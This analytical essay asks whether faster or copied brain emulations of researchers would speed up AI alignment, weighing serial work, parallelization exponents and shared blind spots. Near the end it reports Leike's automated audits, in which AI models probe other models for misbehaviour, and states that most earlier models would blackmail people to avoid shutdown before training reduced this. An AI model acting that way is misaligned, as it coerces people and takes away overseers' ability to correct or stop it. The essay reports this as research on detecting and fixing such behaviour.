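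Some estimates are far higher. *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* compares how many sequential operations a chip and a brain can do per second. A fast processor core does about 1.2 × 10¹⁰. A signal takes at least half a millisecond to cross a synapse, so a chain of neurons can fire at most 2,000 times a second. If each firing is worth 1 to 100 operations, the brain does 2,000 to 200,000 sequential operations a second. Dividing the processor's rate by the brain's gives a speed-up of 60,000 to 6 million. But the essay warns that memory and network delays would lower this, and the memo's calculation shows by how much on present hardware. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* similarly criticizes comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons.

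The first emulations could well run slower than a living brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons on 27 processors and needed 50 days for one second of brain activity. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips took about two minutes to simulate one second.

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explains why the first emulation might be slow. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will run an emulation as soon as a computer can run one at all, and it will run very slowly. If scanning is the last obstacle, faster computers will already exist when the first scan is ready. Sandberg and Bostrom thought even early emulations would probably run close to real time. Most simulations in 2008 were 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology, but Sandberg and Bostrom attributed this to how researchers chose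 the size of their models. Since nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail or model how its neurons learn, hardware will probably not be the last obstacle. Real time is therefore a fair guess for a well-funded first emulation, and a speed-up of 1,000 times is a very optimistic one.

### Copies or speed

Anyone with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between running more copies and running each copy faster. Ignoring memory and signalling, the two multiply:

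copies × speed-up = operations available per second / operations per subjective second.

With 10²¹ operations a second and minds that need 10¹⁵ each, the right-hand side is a million. The owner could run a million minds at human speed, or a thousand at 1,000 times human speed. Either way, the minds would do a million subjective years of work in a calendar year. The table shows what the same computer could do under less favorable assumptions.

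| Operations per subjective second | Source of the figure | What 10²¹ operations a second would run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, matching task performance | 1,000,000 minds at human speed |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 1,000 minds at human speed |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Zanichelli and colleagues | 70 minds at human speed |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 1 mind at a tenth of human speed |
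| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 1 mind at 1/10,000 of human speed |

In the last row, a subjective day takes 27 years. Reaching 10²¹ operations a second would take about 15 million H100s, since each does about 67 trillion a second on the kind of code that brain simulation needs.

Memory requirements favor running an emulation faster over running more copies. Ten copies need ten times the memory of one, but running one copy five times faster takes no extra memory. By the memo's estimates, a set of chips large enough to hold an emulation has spare computing power, so its owner can run the emulation at about five times human speed for almost no extra cost. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour at that speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation would be far too expensive for work that ordinary people could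 divide among themselves.

### Work that more people cannot shorten

Some work is serial and can't be shared out in that way, so nothing can substitute for speed there. In a toy model from Soares, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces of serial work that each take 25 years.

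Forty people could do all of this in 25 years, with four of them on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Hiring ten thousand people would not get it done any sooner. Soares points out that if dangerous AI were 26 years away, losing two of those years would be fatal even if the 900 person-years of parallel work were already done. Forty emulations running at 10 times human speed would finish everything in 2.5 years.

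A cheaper division of labor also seems possible under the model. Four emulations at a speed-up of 5 would finish the long pieces in five years, the same time 180 ordinary researchers would need for the other 900 person-years of work. The emulations would cost about $7 billion in chip time at the memo's prices, but no number of extra staff could finish the long pieces as quickly.

Soares doesn't claim that his numbers are accurate, and even his figure of 25 years is a guess. He believes in long stretches of serial work because he doubts that anyone could have arrived at general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without going away for several years to rework the basic concepts. Researchers disagree about how much of alignment is like this. The model also oversimplifies the parallel part, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles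 their progress, which economists describe with a parallelization exponent.

### Waiting for the outside world

A speed-up shortens only the steps that take place inside the emulation. The rest of the work, such as experiments and other people's replies, takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to predict how much a faster processor will help, describes the effect. If a share *f* of a 25-year piece of work waits on the outside world and the speed-up is *s*, then

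time = 25 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

With *f* = 0.1 and *s* = 100, the work takes 25 × (0.1 + 0.009), or about 2.7 years. No speed-up, however large, gets it below 2.5 years. The table gives the calendar years for other values.

| Share waiting on the outside world | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
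| 10% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 11.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The first few multiples of speed save the most time. When a tenth of the work has to wait on the outside world, a speed-up of 5 already saves 18 of the 25 years, and going from 5 to 100 saves only about four more. The memo's low ceiling on speed is therefore less damaging than it first looks, unless the work is almost pure thought, in which case each further increase in speed would shorten the work proportionally.

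The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed, though. A researcher who has a subjective month to plan each experiment will probably need fewer of them, and may be able to run several at once. Longer thought might also answer some questions that people settle by trial and error. The effect must vary a great deal between fields, because a mathematician can do nearly everything at a desk, while a chemist cannot work out most of what a reaction will do by reasoning alone.

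### A year in a sealed room

Branwen's essay explores the same limits using a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for each day outside. The room opens only once per outside day, so its occupants go a year without messages or supplies. Branwen asks what people would use such a room for and finds surprisingly few uses.

Researchers would have only what they brought with them. If a laptop failed or they needed another paper, a problem that an email would have solved could hold them up until the door opened. Even a review of published studies would run into trouble, because authors often leave out numbers that the reviewer has to ask them for. Physical work would be harder still. When a team came out with a year's worth of new software, other people would still have to test, review and install it at the ordinary pace.

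The lack of criticism would do more harm than the lack of equipment. Researchers explain and defend their work to others, who catch small mistakes before they turn into large ones. A person alone can spend months on a dead end or reinvent a standard result from a neighboring field. Branwen notes that people seem to be worse at finding faults in their own ideas than in other people's. A group in the room would do better, but its members could still talk each other into a bad approach with nobody outside to object. People in the room would also age a year for every day outside, so a scholar who came out with a dozen doctorates would have spent most of a lifetime earning them.

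An emulation avoids many of the sealed room's limits. It can use the internet and order equipment, and it doesn't age as a body does. It can work on another project while it waits, or slow itself down until an answer arrives. Branwen suspects that people who dismiss fast emulations as brains in a box are picturing the sealed room, and thinks the comparison fails for these reasons.

He is right about the equipment and the aging, but an emulation only partly escapes the lack of criticism. At a speed-up of 365, a web page that loads in a second seems to take six minutes, which is only an annoyance. But an hour's conversation with a human colleague lasts 15 subjective days, and a comment that arrives the next day is a subjective year late, by which time the emulation may have built a lot of work on the mistake it points out. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes how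 signals also seem to travel more slowly the faster a mind runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, a message sent across the Atlantic at the speed of light takes about 20 subjective seconds.

At a speed-up of 5, waiting for people at normal speed to reply would mostly stop being a problem. A reply the next morning would feel to the emulation like a reply within the week, and many scientists already work with collaborators who are slower than that. Emulations running at the same high speed could also criticize one another, though copies of one person would tend to miss the same mistakes.

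### Experiments and slow colleagues

Much current alignment research consists of training AI models and testing how they behave. Running a researcher faster doesn't speed up the training. If a training run takes a week, a researcher at 100 times normal speed waits almost two subjective years for the result, and one at 5 times normal speed waits five weeks. The emulations would also use chips that the experiments need. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. A laboratory that put most of its hardware into fast researchers could have little left for their experiments.

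Waiting for outside information matters less for theory. An emulation working on the basic concepts of alignment might need only a few outside facts a year, and could spend almost none of its time waiting for them. Theory may also matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because of the limits on testing dangerous AI. But theory would also have the fewest checks on it, even though it would speed up the most.

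The forty emulations in the example above would produce 1,000 person-years of research in 2.5 years, and people working at human speed would then have to decide whether to rely on it. If they insisted on following the reasoning themselves, their reading could take longer than the research did. Trusting the emulations would save that time but give up one of the few independent checks on the work. Formal proofs would avoid this trade-off, but most arguments about whether an AI is safe aren't formal proofs.

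### Whether a mind lasts for centuries

All of this assumes that the emulation remains a good researcher for as long as it runs. A human career seldom lasts more than 50 or 60 years. At a speed-up of 100, an emulation would pass that in under a year, and there is little evidence about how well a mind does research after that long.

One danger, the memo argues, is that small errors in modelling the slow changes in synapses would act like a drug taken for years. The emulation might still be recognizably the same person, but with altered moods, personality and ability to learn. Engineers might not notice this in short tests. To confirm that a mind stays sound for a subjective century, they would have to run it for that long, which takes 20 years at five times normal speed.

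Even a perfect emulation could become set in its ways. Soares thinks technical fields often advance when a generation grows up with the old framework, learns enough from it to see the problem, and is young enough to find a new approach. It isn't clear how much this depends on having a young brain, which an emulation could keep indefinitely, and how much on having fewer years invested in an idea. Einstein's decades of unsuccessful work on a unified theory probably had more to do with his investment in an idea than with an aging brain, so running him ten times faster would have led to the same failure in three years.

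Flexibility would matter most if alignment is insight-limited. Under the test-theory model described earlier, a researcher whose ability falls 4 SDs short of a problem's difficulty might succeed in one attempt out of 81. If each attempt takes ten years, 81 attempts take 810 subjective years, or about eight calendar years at a speed-up of 100. Speed could then make up for a great deal of missing ability, but only if the researcher can drop a failed approach 80 times and start afresh. At a speed-up of 5, the same attempts would take 162 calendar years, which is too long to help.

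Engineers could save an emulation's state and restart it from an earlier point whenever it became stale or strange, but the restarted mind would lose whatever its predecessor had not written down. Engineers could also emulate someone young and have each new copy learn the field from the latest framework, creating a kind of artificial new generation. At a speed-up of 10, ten subjective years of study would take one calendar year. Each copy would have the same temperament, however, and might be drawn to the same approaches.

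A fast researcher would also need a tolerable virtual environment. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a crude one to be enough for testing, but thought a person who had to stay in it would probably find it confining. They estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations a second at human speed. That is negligible next to a brain that needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, but it would be a sizable part of the total computation for a mind streamlined to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. The requirement grows in proportion to the speed-up, because the environment has to run as fast as the person does.

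## What copying a researcher many times would add

Copying an emulated researcher gives a project many people of the same ability working at once, whereas running the emulation faster gives one mind more time. Each copy starts with what the original knew when scanned, so no copy is more capable than the original was. The size of the gain depends on how well the copies can divide the research among themselves.

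### The best person in every post

Copying would let a field fill every post with someone as good as its best member, which no field can do now. Suppose the typical researcher in a field of a hundred is 3 SDs above the mean in ability and the best is at 5. If output doubles with each SD, the working figure from the studies of gifted people, a hundred copies of the best researcher would do four times as much work as the present hundred. A project could also copy one person for the theory and another for the programming.

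Copies would arrive already trained. Someone who spends ten years after school learning a field and then thirty years working in it has spent a quarter of that time on preparation, and doubling the size of a field means waiting for newcomers to train. An emulation project would need to train a researcher only once. New copies could also start with skills learned later. If a new method takes a month to master, one emulation could master it, and engineers could make the next hundred copies from that one.

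The economist Robin Hanson expects organizations to go further and copy whole teams. He argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that a team whose members already work well together is worth copying as a unit, because a new team takes a long time to learn who knows what and whom to rely on. Copies of a single person would have less of this to learn, since each has a good idea of how the others think and starts with the same goals.

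According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom counts shared goals among the advantages of digital minds that can be duplicated, and adds that some kinds of AI could share memories too. Sharing memories might be difficult for emulations, because two copies that had worked apart for a year would have stored what they learned in different changes to their synapses, and nobody knows how to merge them. The copies would have to tell each other what they had found, as other colleagues do.

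The early deaths of scientists give some evidence of how much an outstanding researcher adds to other people's work. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star died, co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Co-authors who worked on similar topics lost more, so the stars were probably supplying ideas as well as money and contacts. Copies of a star could supply those ideas to many groups at once. But an effect of 5 to 8% per colleague is modest, and most of a copy's contribution would be its own research.

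### The research equation

Economists who study growth use an equation that separates the effect of headcount from the difficulty of the problems. In the version that Jones (2021) gives in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a technology at level *A* improves at a proportional rate of

growth rate of *A* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *R* is the number of researchers and *λ* is the parallelization exponent. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The other exponent, *β*, measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the technology advances.

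*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates *β*, and its best-known case is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Semiconductor firms meanwhile increased their research effort 18-fold, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Each researcher was therefore producing about an eighteenth as much proportional improvement by the end, a fall of 6.8% a year. Dividing that by the 35% growth in density gives a *β* of about 0.2.

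The *β* for semiconductors is low. Each step was only slightly harder than the last, and output per researcher fell steeply because firms pushed the technology so far. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed a little, which implies a *β* above 3.

A physicist who commented on the *Superintelligence 5* notes described the same thing happening within a few years in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers put a flake on a surface, attached wires and measured it at low temperature. Later, to publish a paper, he had to stack two clean sheets with an insulating layer between them, place wires at exact positions and then destroy the surface underneath. He had done one of the simple experiments himself, so it was no longer new research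 for anyone else.

Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting scarcer. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but that growth not explained by patents has declined. This would change how economists interpret *β*, but it doesn't show how much faster a field moves when its headcount rises, which is the part of the equation that copying affects.

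### What a thousand times more researchers would do

Economists usually ask what keeps growth going forever. Alignment is closer to a target that researchers need to reach once. Solving the equation for the time *T* that a constant number of researchers needs to get from level *A*₀ to level *A*₁ gives

*T* = (*A*₁^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*β* × *R*^*λ*).

Difficulty determines the numerator, and the number of researchers appears only in the denominator, as *R*^*λ*. Having 1,000 times as many researchers therefore divides the time the work takes by 1,000^*λ*, however fast the ideas get harder. The table gives this factor for several values of *λ*.

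| Increase in researchers | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.7 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 4 | 16 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 | 40 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

With a thousand times more researchers, a 30-year project would take seven and a half years if the exponent is 0.2, about two years if it is 0.4, and about three months if it is 0.7.

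The first emulation projects would run far fewer copies than the lower rows show. The memo on brain emulation and the AI transition estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips per emulation, so a thousand copies would occupy 10 to 40 million chips. Ten copies are more plausible, and if they replaced a single researcher, they would make progress 2.5 to 5 times as fast.

### Evidence for the exponent

Estimates of *λ* are poor, and Bloom and colleagues write that there is no consensus on its value. They assume a value of 1 in their main results and use 0.75 as a check. With 0.75, the estimated decline in semiconductor research productivity falls from 6.8% a year to 5.1%. They also mention work that considers values above 1, which are possible if researchers make one another more productive.

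Long records of growth can't determine *λ* on its own, because in Jones's model steady growth reveals only the ratio of *λ* to *β*. The history of chips fits a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 0.2 and a *λ* of 0.4 with a *β* of 0.08 equally well. With 1,000 times more chip researchers, progress would have been 1,000 times faster under the first pair and 16 times faster under the second.

Other economists have estimated the exponent by comparing countries, industries or periods with different amounts of research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled these estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor. This average is the main reason to take the left-hand column of the table seriously, although the studies cover whole economies and industries, not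 small theoretical fields.

The exponent might be higher for copies than for people, because a field that hires a thousand more people usually has to accept less able ones, while every copy is as able as the first. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the diminishing returns to this fall in average ability. If they are right and the exponent for human researchers is 0.4, the exponent for copies would be 0.7, and the gain from a thousandfold increase would be 126 times instead of 16.

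This adjustment applies only to studies that measure research effort by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues already give less weight to less able researchers, because those researchers earn less. Studies that use spending without adjusting for wages underestimate returns when a field expands quickly, because salaries rise and spending grows faster than the amount of research. Copies wouldn't bid up salaries, though a large project might well bid up the price of chips.

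There are also reasons to expect a lower exponent. Economists estimate it from fields that grew over decades, and Bloom and colleagues suspect that doubling research within a single year would have a weaker effect. Copying could multiply a field's headcount in a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that researchers share out the easily divided tasks first, so that each increase in headcount adds less than the last. In one version, the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from 100 researchers to 100,000 would speed up progress only 2.5 times.

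### The cost of keeping up

Even if researchers never duplicate each other's work, they have to learn what the others have found. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community of *N* researchers who take turns at random. A researcher at the front of knowledge pushes it forward, and one who has fallen behind catches up. Just after an advance, only one person is at the front. Each turn that goes to someone behind brings one more person to the front, until someone at the front gets a turn and advances it again.

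This is the same arithmetic as the puzzle of how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. A community of *N* researchers takes about 1.25 × √*N* turns to make each advance. The number of turns it takes per year grows in proportion to *N*, so its speed grows as √*N*, an exponent of 0.5. About one turn in 12 advances the field when there are 100 researchers, and about one in 400 when there are 100,000. The other turns are spent catching up.

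The model assumes that all researchers work on a single front. If they split into groups working on unrelated questions, each researcher would have less to keep up with, as long as nobody needed to combine the groups' results. However, the same paper cites some evidence for the general effect. A study by Chu and Evans found that progress per researcher is slower in larger fields, even when the fields are equally mature.

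Copies might keep up with each other's work with less effort than other researchers need, because each would know the others' background and could write for a reader exactly like itself, but they would still have to read that work.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit, although every exponent in the table implies that it could. In his example, a robot factory's productivity would not double within ten minutes however many of today's engineers worked on it, because someone has to identify, install and test each round of improvements before the next can begin.

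Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people divide a job, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. In his model, useful research effort at any moment is the smaller of the effort available and the amount this technology can absorb. He thinks the limit so far has usually been the number of researchers, but after a sudden increase in that number, it could be the technology for dividing work among them.

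He applies this to AI systems that improve their own algorithms and so create more AI researchers. There are three cases, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with the supply of research effort, the usual prediction holds, and progress keeps accelerating.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates without limit, but the acceleration is slower.
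- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a runaway acceleration.

An emulation project need not have that feedback loop, because alignment researchers don't produce more alignment researchers by doing their jobs well. The ceiling on useful headcount matters to it more directly. Suppose alignment can use only 100 times its present headcount, and progress scales with headcount to the power of 0.7 up to that point. A project that supplied 1,000 times the headcount would then speed up progress 25 times instead of 126 times, and nine-tenths of the copies would contribute nothing until someone found useful work for them.

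Nobody knows how high the ceiling on gains from adding researchers is in any field. Trammell calls this an important, barely studied question, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He also expects artificial researchers to raise the ceiling considerably when they first arrive, because new instances can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and records without needing years to get up to speed. Much of this would also apply to emulations.

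### The same mistakes many times over

Identical copies might make less progress than researchers who disagree. Trammell points out that instances of a current AI model would share the same biases even if each were as smart as Einstein. He suspects that a hundred copies of Einstein could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein did with Niels Bohr to argue against. Bohr defended the view that quantum theory gives only probabilities because nature itself is not fully determined. Einstein never accepted this and spent years devising thought experiments against it. Answering them forced Bohr to clarify his position, and one of them, published in 1935, led other physicists to the modern understanding of entanglement. A hundred Einsteins would presumably have agreed that the theory was incomplete, with nobody to argue the other side.

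Copies of one person make the same errors because they usually share the causes. Someone overlooks a possibility because of what they studied, the examples that come to mind and the kind of argument they find convincing. A copy has the same memories and tastes, so the same evidence is likely to lead it to the same wrong conclusion. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a thought experiment about research firms, suspected that a thousand parallel groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

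Shared blind spots would severely limit what extra copies add to reviewing. Suppose a good reviewer misses a serious flaw in a safety argument 20% of the time. If ten reviewers miss flaws independently, all ten will miss the same one about once in 10 million cases. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one person, and half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot inherited from the original. All ten copies will then miss the flaw about 10% of the time, and so will a thousand copies. Adding copies of a second person with unrelated blind spots would reduce this to about 1%.

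Copying limits the search for new ideas in a similar way. If a field has 20 possible approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working, researchers who try them all have an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies who try only the three approaches they all find promising have a 27% chance. Under the test-theory model, someone 4 SDs short of a problem needs 81 independent attempts for better than even odds of solving it, but 81 copies would do much worse if most of them made the same attempt.

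Shared blind spots matter less for work with clear answers. In a search for a proof that a computer can check, they waste effort but don't let false results through.

### Making the copies differ

Using many originals could reduce this problem, but each one would have to be scanned, which takes far more resources than copying. The best-developed scanning methods cut a preserved brain into thin slices, so the researcher must already be dead. There are few first-rate alignment researchers, and few of their brains would be available for scanning. Many of these researchers also trained in the same places and read the same papers, so their blind spots would overlap more than those in the example above.

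In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose copying only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and excluding project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured. They want a competent researcher with strong benevolent values who is also passive and dislikes conflict. A preference for passivity is understandable when the person may become very powerful. But a hundred copies of someone who dislikes conflict would make poor critics, so a project would probably have to choose some originals who readily disagree with others.

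A cheaper remedy is to give copies different training. Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation starts as an exact replica of the original's personality and is then shaped by its own experience. A project could have one copy study mathematics and another study the history of failed scientific theories for several subjective years. This would use up some of the time that copying saved, but the project could then make more copies of each trained copy.

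Giving copies different training might help, but how much is uncertain. Identical twins share their genes and usually a home, and their scores on personality questionnaires correlate at only about 0.5. But some of the difference between twins arises before birth and in childhood, and copies of an adult brain would share all of that early development. Different training would probably change the copies' knowledge more easily than their judgement.

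Projects could also assign some copies to look for flaws in the others' work. Engineers could start a reviewer from a saved state of the original that predates the project. That reviewer would know the field but wouldn't have spent years on the answer, so it should be less attached to it. It would still share any blind spots the original already had.

Assigned criticism also seems to work less well than real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups in which one person truly held a minority view came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played that part. A copy told to argue against a plan it privately finds convincing would also be playing a part.

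A second study of early deaths suggests that a field dominated by one mind might discourage outsiders. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. Former collaborators published less in the area afterwards. Outsiders published about 8% more and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader during the leader's lifetime. A researcher with a thousand copies would never leave the field, and the copies would sit on every committee that decides which outsiders get hardware.

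### How copies might organize

How a project groups its researchers could matter as much as how many it has. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a paper as disruptive when later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that readers took it as a new starting point. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop ideas that were already popular. The same pattern appeared when individuals moved between teams of different sizes, so it isn't only due to different kinds of people joining small teams.

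The disruption measure depends on how authors cite, including how many references they list, and a field needs development as well as disruption. Still, the finding is a reason to divide 1,000 copies into 200 groups of five, particularly if alignment needs new concepts. It is unclear whether five copies of one person would behave like a team of five or like one author with more time.

Hanson expects a looser arrangement, in which emulations constantly make short-lived copies that he calls spurs. A spur does one task, perhaps lasting a few hours, and then ends or retires. A researcher could make fifty in the morning, have each read one paper or attempt one proof, and collect their reports in the evening. The researcher would then have to read the reports, and would lose anything the spurs noticed but didn't write down. Some originals would also refuse to live this way, since each spur would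 remember expecting a future.

In Hanson's competitive economy, employers choose the most productive emulations, so most workers descend from a small number of originals. A project needs people who think differently from one another to catch its own errors. A project run for safety wouldn't have to follow the market, but its managers would face a milder form of the same temptation, because each extra copy of their best researcher would look more useful than a copy of someone less productive who thinks differently.

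In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could delete a copy when its task was done and start the next from a saved state that the group had already tested and trusted. It would lose little to theft, idleness or rivalry. Shulman thinks these groups could help solve global coordination problems, but could also override everyone else's values more easily than separate individuals could.

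That danger applies to a research project too. Outsiders often learn of a conspiracy because a member objects, and a group of copies that agree about nearly everything may have no such member. Restarting copies from a trusted state would keep their motives closer to those of the person supervisors had tested, but it would also erase the separate experience that made the copies useful critics of one another. A project would have to decide how many subjective months to run each copy before resetting it, and nobody has any evidence about how quickly copies would diverge.

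## Whether alignment lacks insight or researcher-hours

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the field lacks ideas or researcher-hours, which affects whether enhanced humans or copied emulations would help more. A few people say the real difficulty is that nobody can tell which proposals are good.

### The case that ideas are missing

Soares sorts alignment work by how closely it depends on observing existing AI systems. His clearest example of parallel work is what he calls "AI psychologizing", in which many researchers study how a model thinks and behaves, and few have to wait for others' results. His clearest example of serial work is theory, the search for the right concepts to describe minds and optimization (steering towards a goal). Much current research mixes theory with observation, and he expects extra researchers to help less the more theory it needs. He considers theory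 the bottleneck, which is why a few long serial pieces of work determine the outcome of his toy model.

If any competent theorist could do the work in 25 years, alignment would be limited by researcher-hours, though one person would have to work them in sequence, and one fast emulation might be enough. But Soares also thinks few people can do the work. In his experience, most people make no progress in alignment theory without an intuition to guide them, and people with a promising intuition are rare.

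Benson-Tilsen writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on whether human intelligence amplification would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, that humanity is "still bottlenecked on ideas". His evidence is a list of things nobody knows how to do, which includes building aligned general AI, persuading almost everyone not to build general AI for a century, and curing cancer. The list is weak evidence, because some unsolved problems can be solved with a large amount of ordinary work, and cancer may be one of them. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, mostly because of less smoking, earlier detection and many separate improvements in treatment.

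Benson-Tilsen's argument about what he calls one-shot problems is better. When people can repeat a task, they can try things more or less blindly and learn from the failures what works. If a failure would kill everyone, they have to work out beforehand what will go wrong, and that takes theory. He adds that someone who only wants a powerful AI can build many that don't work and learn from each, whereas someone who wants a safe one may get only one attempt at the version that matters. He concludes that more brainpower should help people get good outcomes more than it helps them cause bad ones.

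Yudkowsky and Soares also want smarter thinkers, but they don't expect a few geniuses to solve alignment quickly. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they describe hoping for a large number of upgraded researchers who would work for years or decades. So even people who think alignment is limited by insight expect it to take many researcher-hours.

### The case for many experiments

Christiano answers the one-shot argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small models that show a particular alignment failure and test remedies on them. They can also set standards for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and check whether their tools meet those standards.

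The first moon landing shows how this can work. Apollo 11 had to succeed the first time, but NASA had already flown the lander without a crew and then with one, and two months earlier Apollo 10 had taken it to within about 15 kilometers of the lunar surface. But rehearsals can mislead when the real thing differs from them. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that used a new solid fuel. They expected about 6 megatons because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, but the bomb yielded 15.

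A lot therefore depends on how closely the last AI that is safe to experiment on resembles the first one that isn't. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, which would give researchers many chances to test their methods on similar systems. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps. Even if progress is smooth, an AI that can't overpower people has a reason to behave well that a stronger AI would lack.

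Christiano concedes that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

Christiano also thinks hardly anyone has tried yet. MIRI looked for a formula for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and didn't find one. He considers this weak evidence that no one can, since MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. The field is still small. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *PSA*, a 2026 post by two AI safety researchers, says that little of the field's work is unarguably aimed directly at aligning superintelligence.

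If alignment lacks effort, more of it should help a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

### What researchers say is slowing them down

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he describes automated audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these audits over six months of 2025. Most earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and some extra training data cut such behavior to almost nothing. His main lesson is that simple interventions work.

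He also gives a rough measure of the value of more labor. Around November 2025, AI tools were writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep those tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools get as much done as 100 without them, the tools make each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. That is a small gain from automating nearly all the coding, which suggests that writing code wasn't the main thing slowing the teams down. However, the managers may have undervalued the tools or wanted to keep people for other reasons.

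Leike's successes involve models whose work people can still read and understand, which he calls alignment "on easy mode". His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success and made little progress. He doesn't think people need to align superintelligence themselves, because they could build an AI that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves. He argues that if humans could solve the problem, that AI could too. But the two sides dispute whether humans could solve it, and a project to emulate today's researchers would also assume that they could.

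Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects the idea that alignment is missing one clever insight. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that the field needs productive ways to turn more computing power into better alignment, which will take repeated rounds of experiments. He thinks AI can help with these but doesn't expect it to solve the problem on its own.

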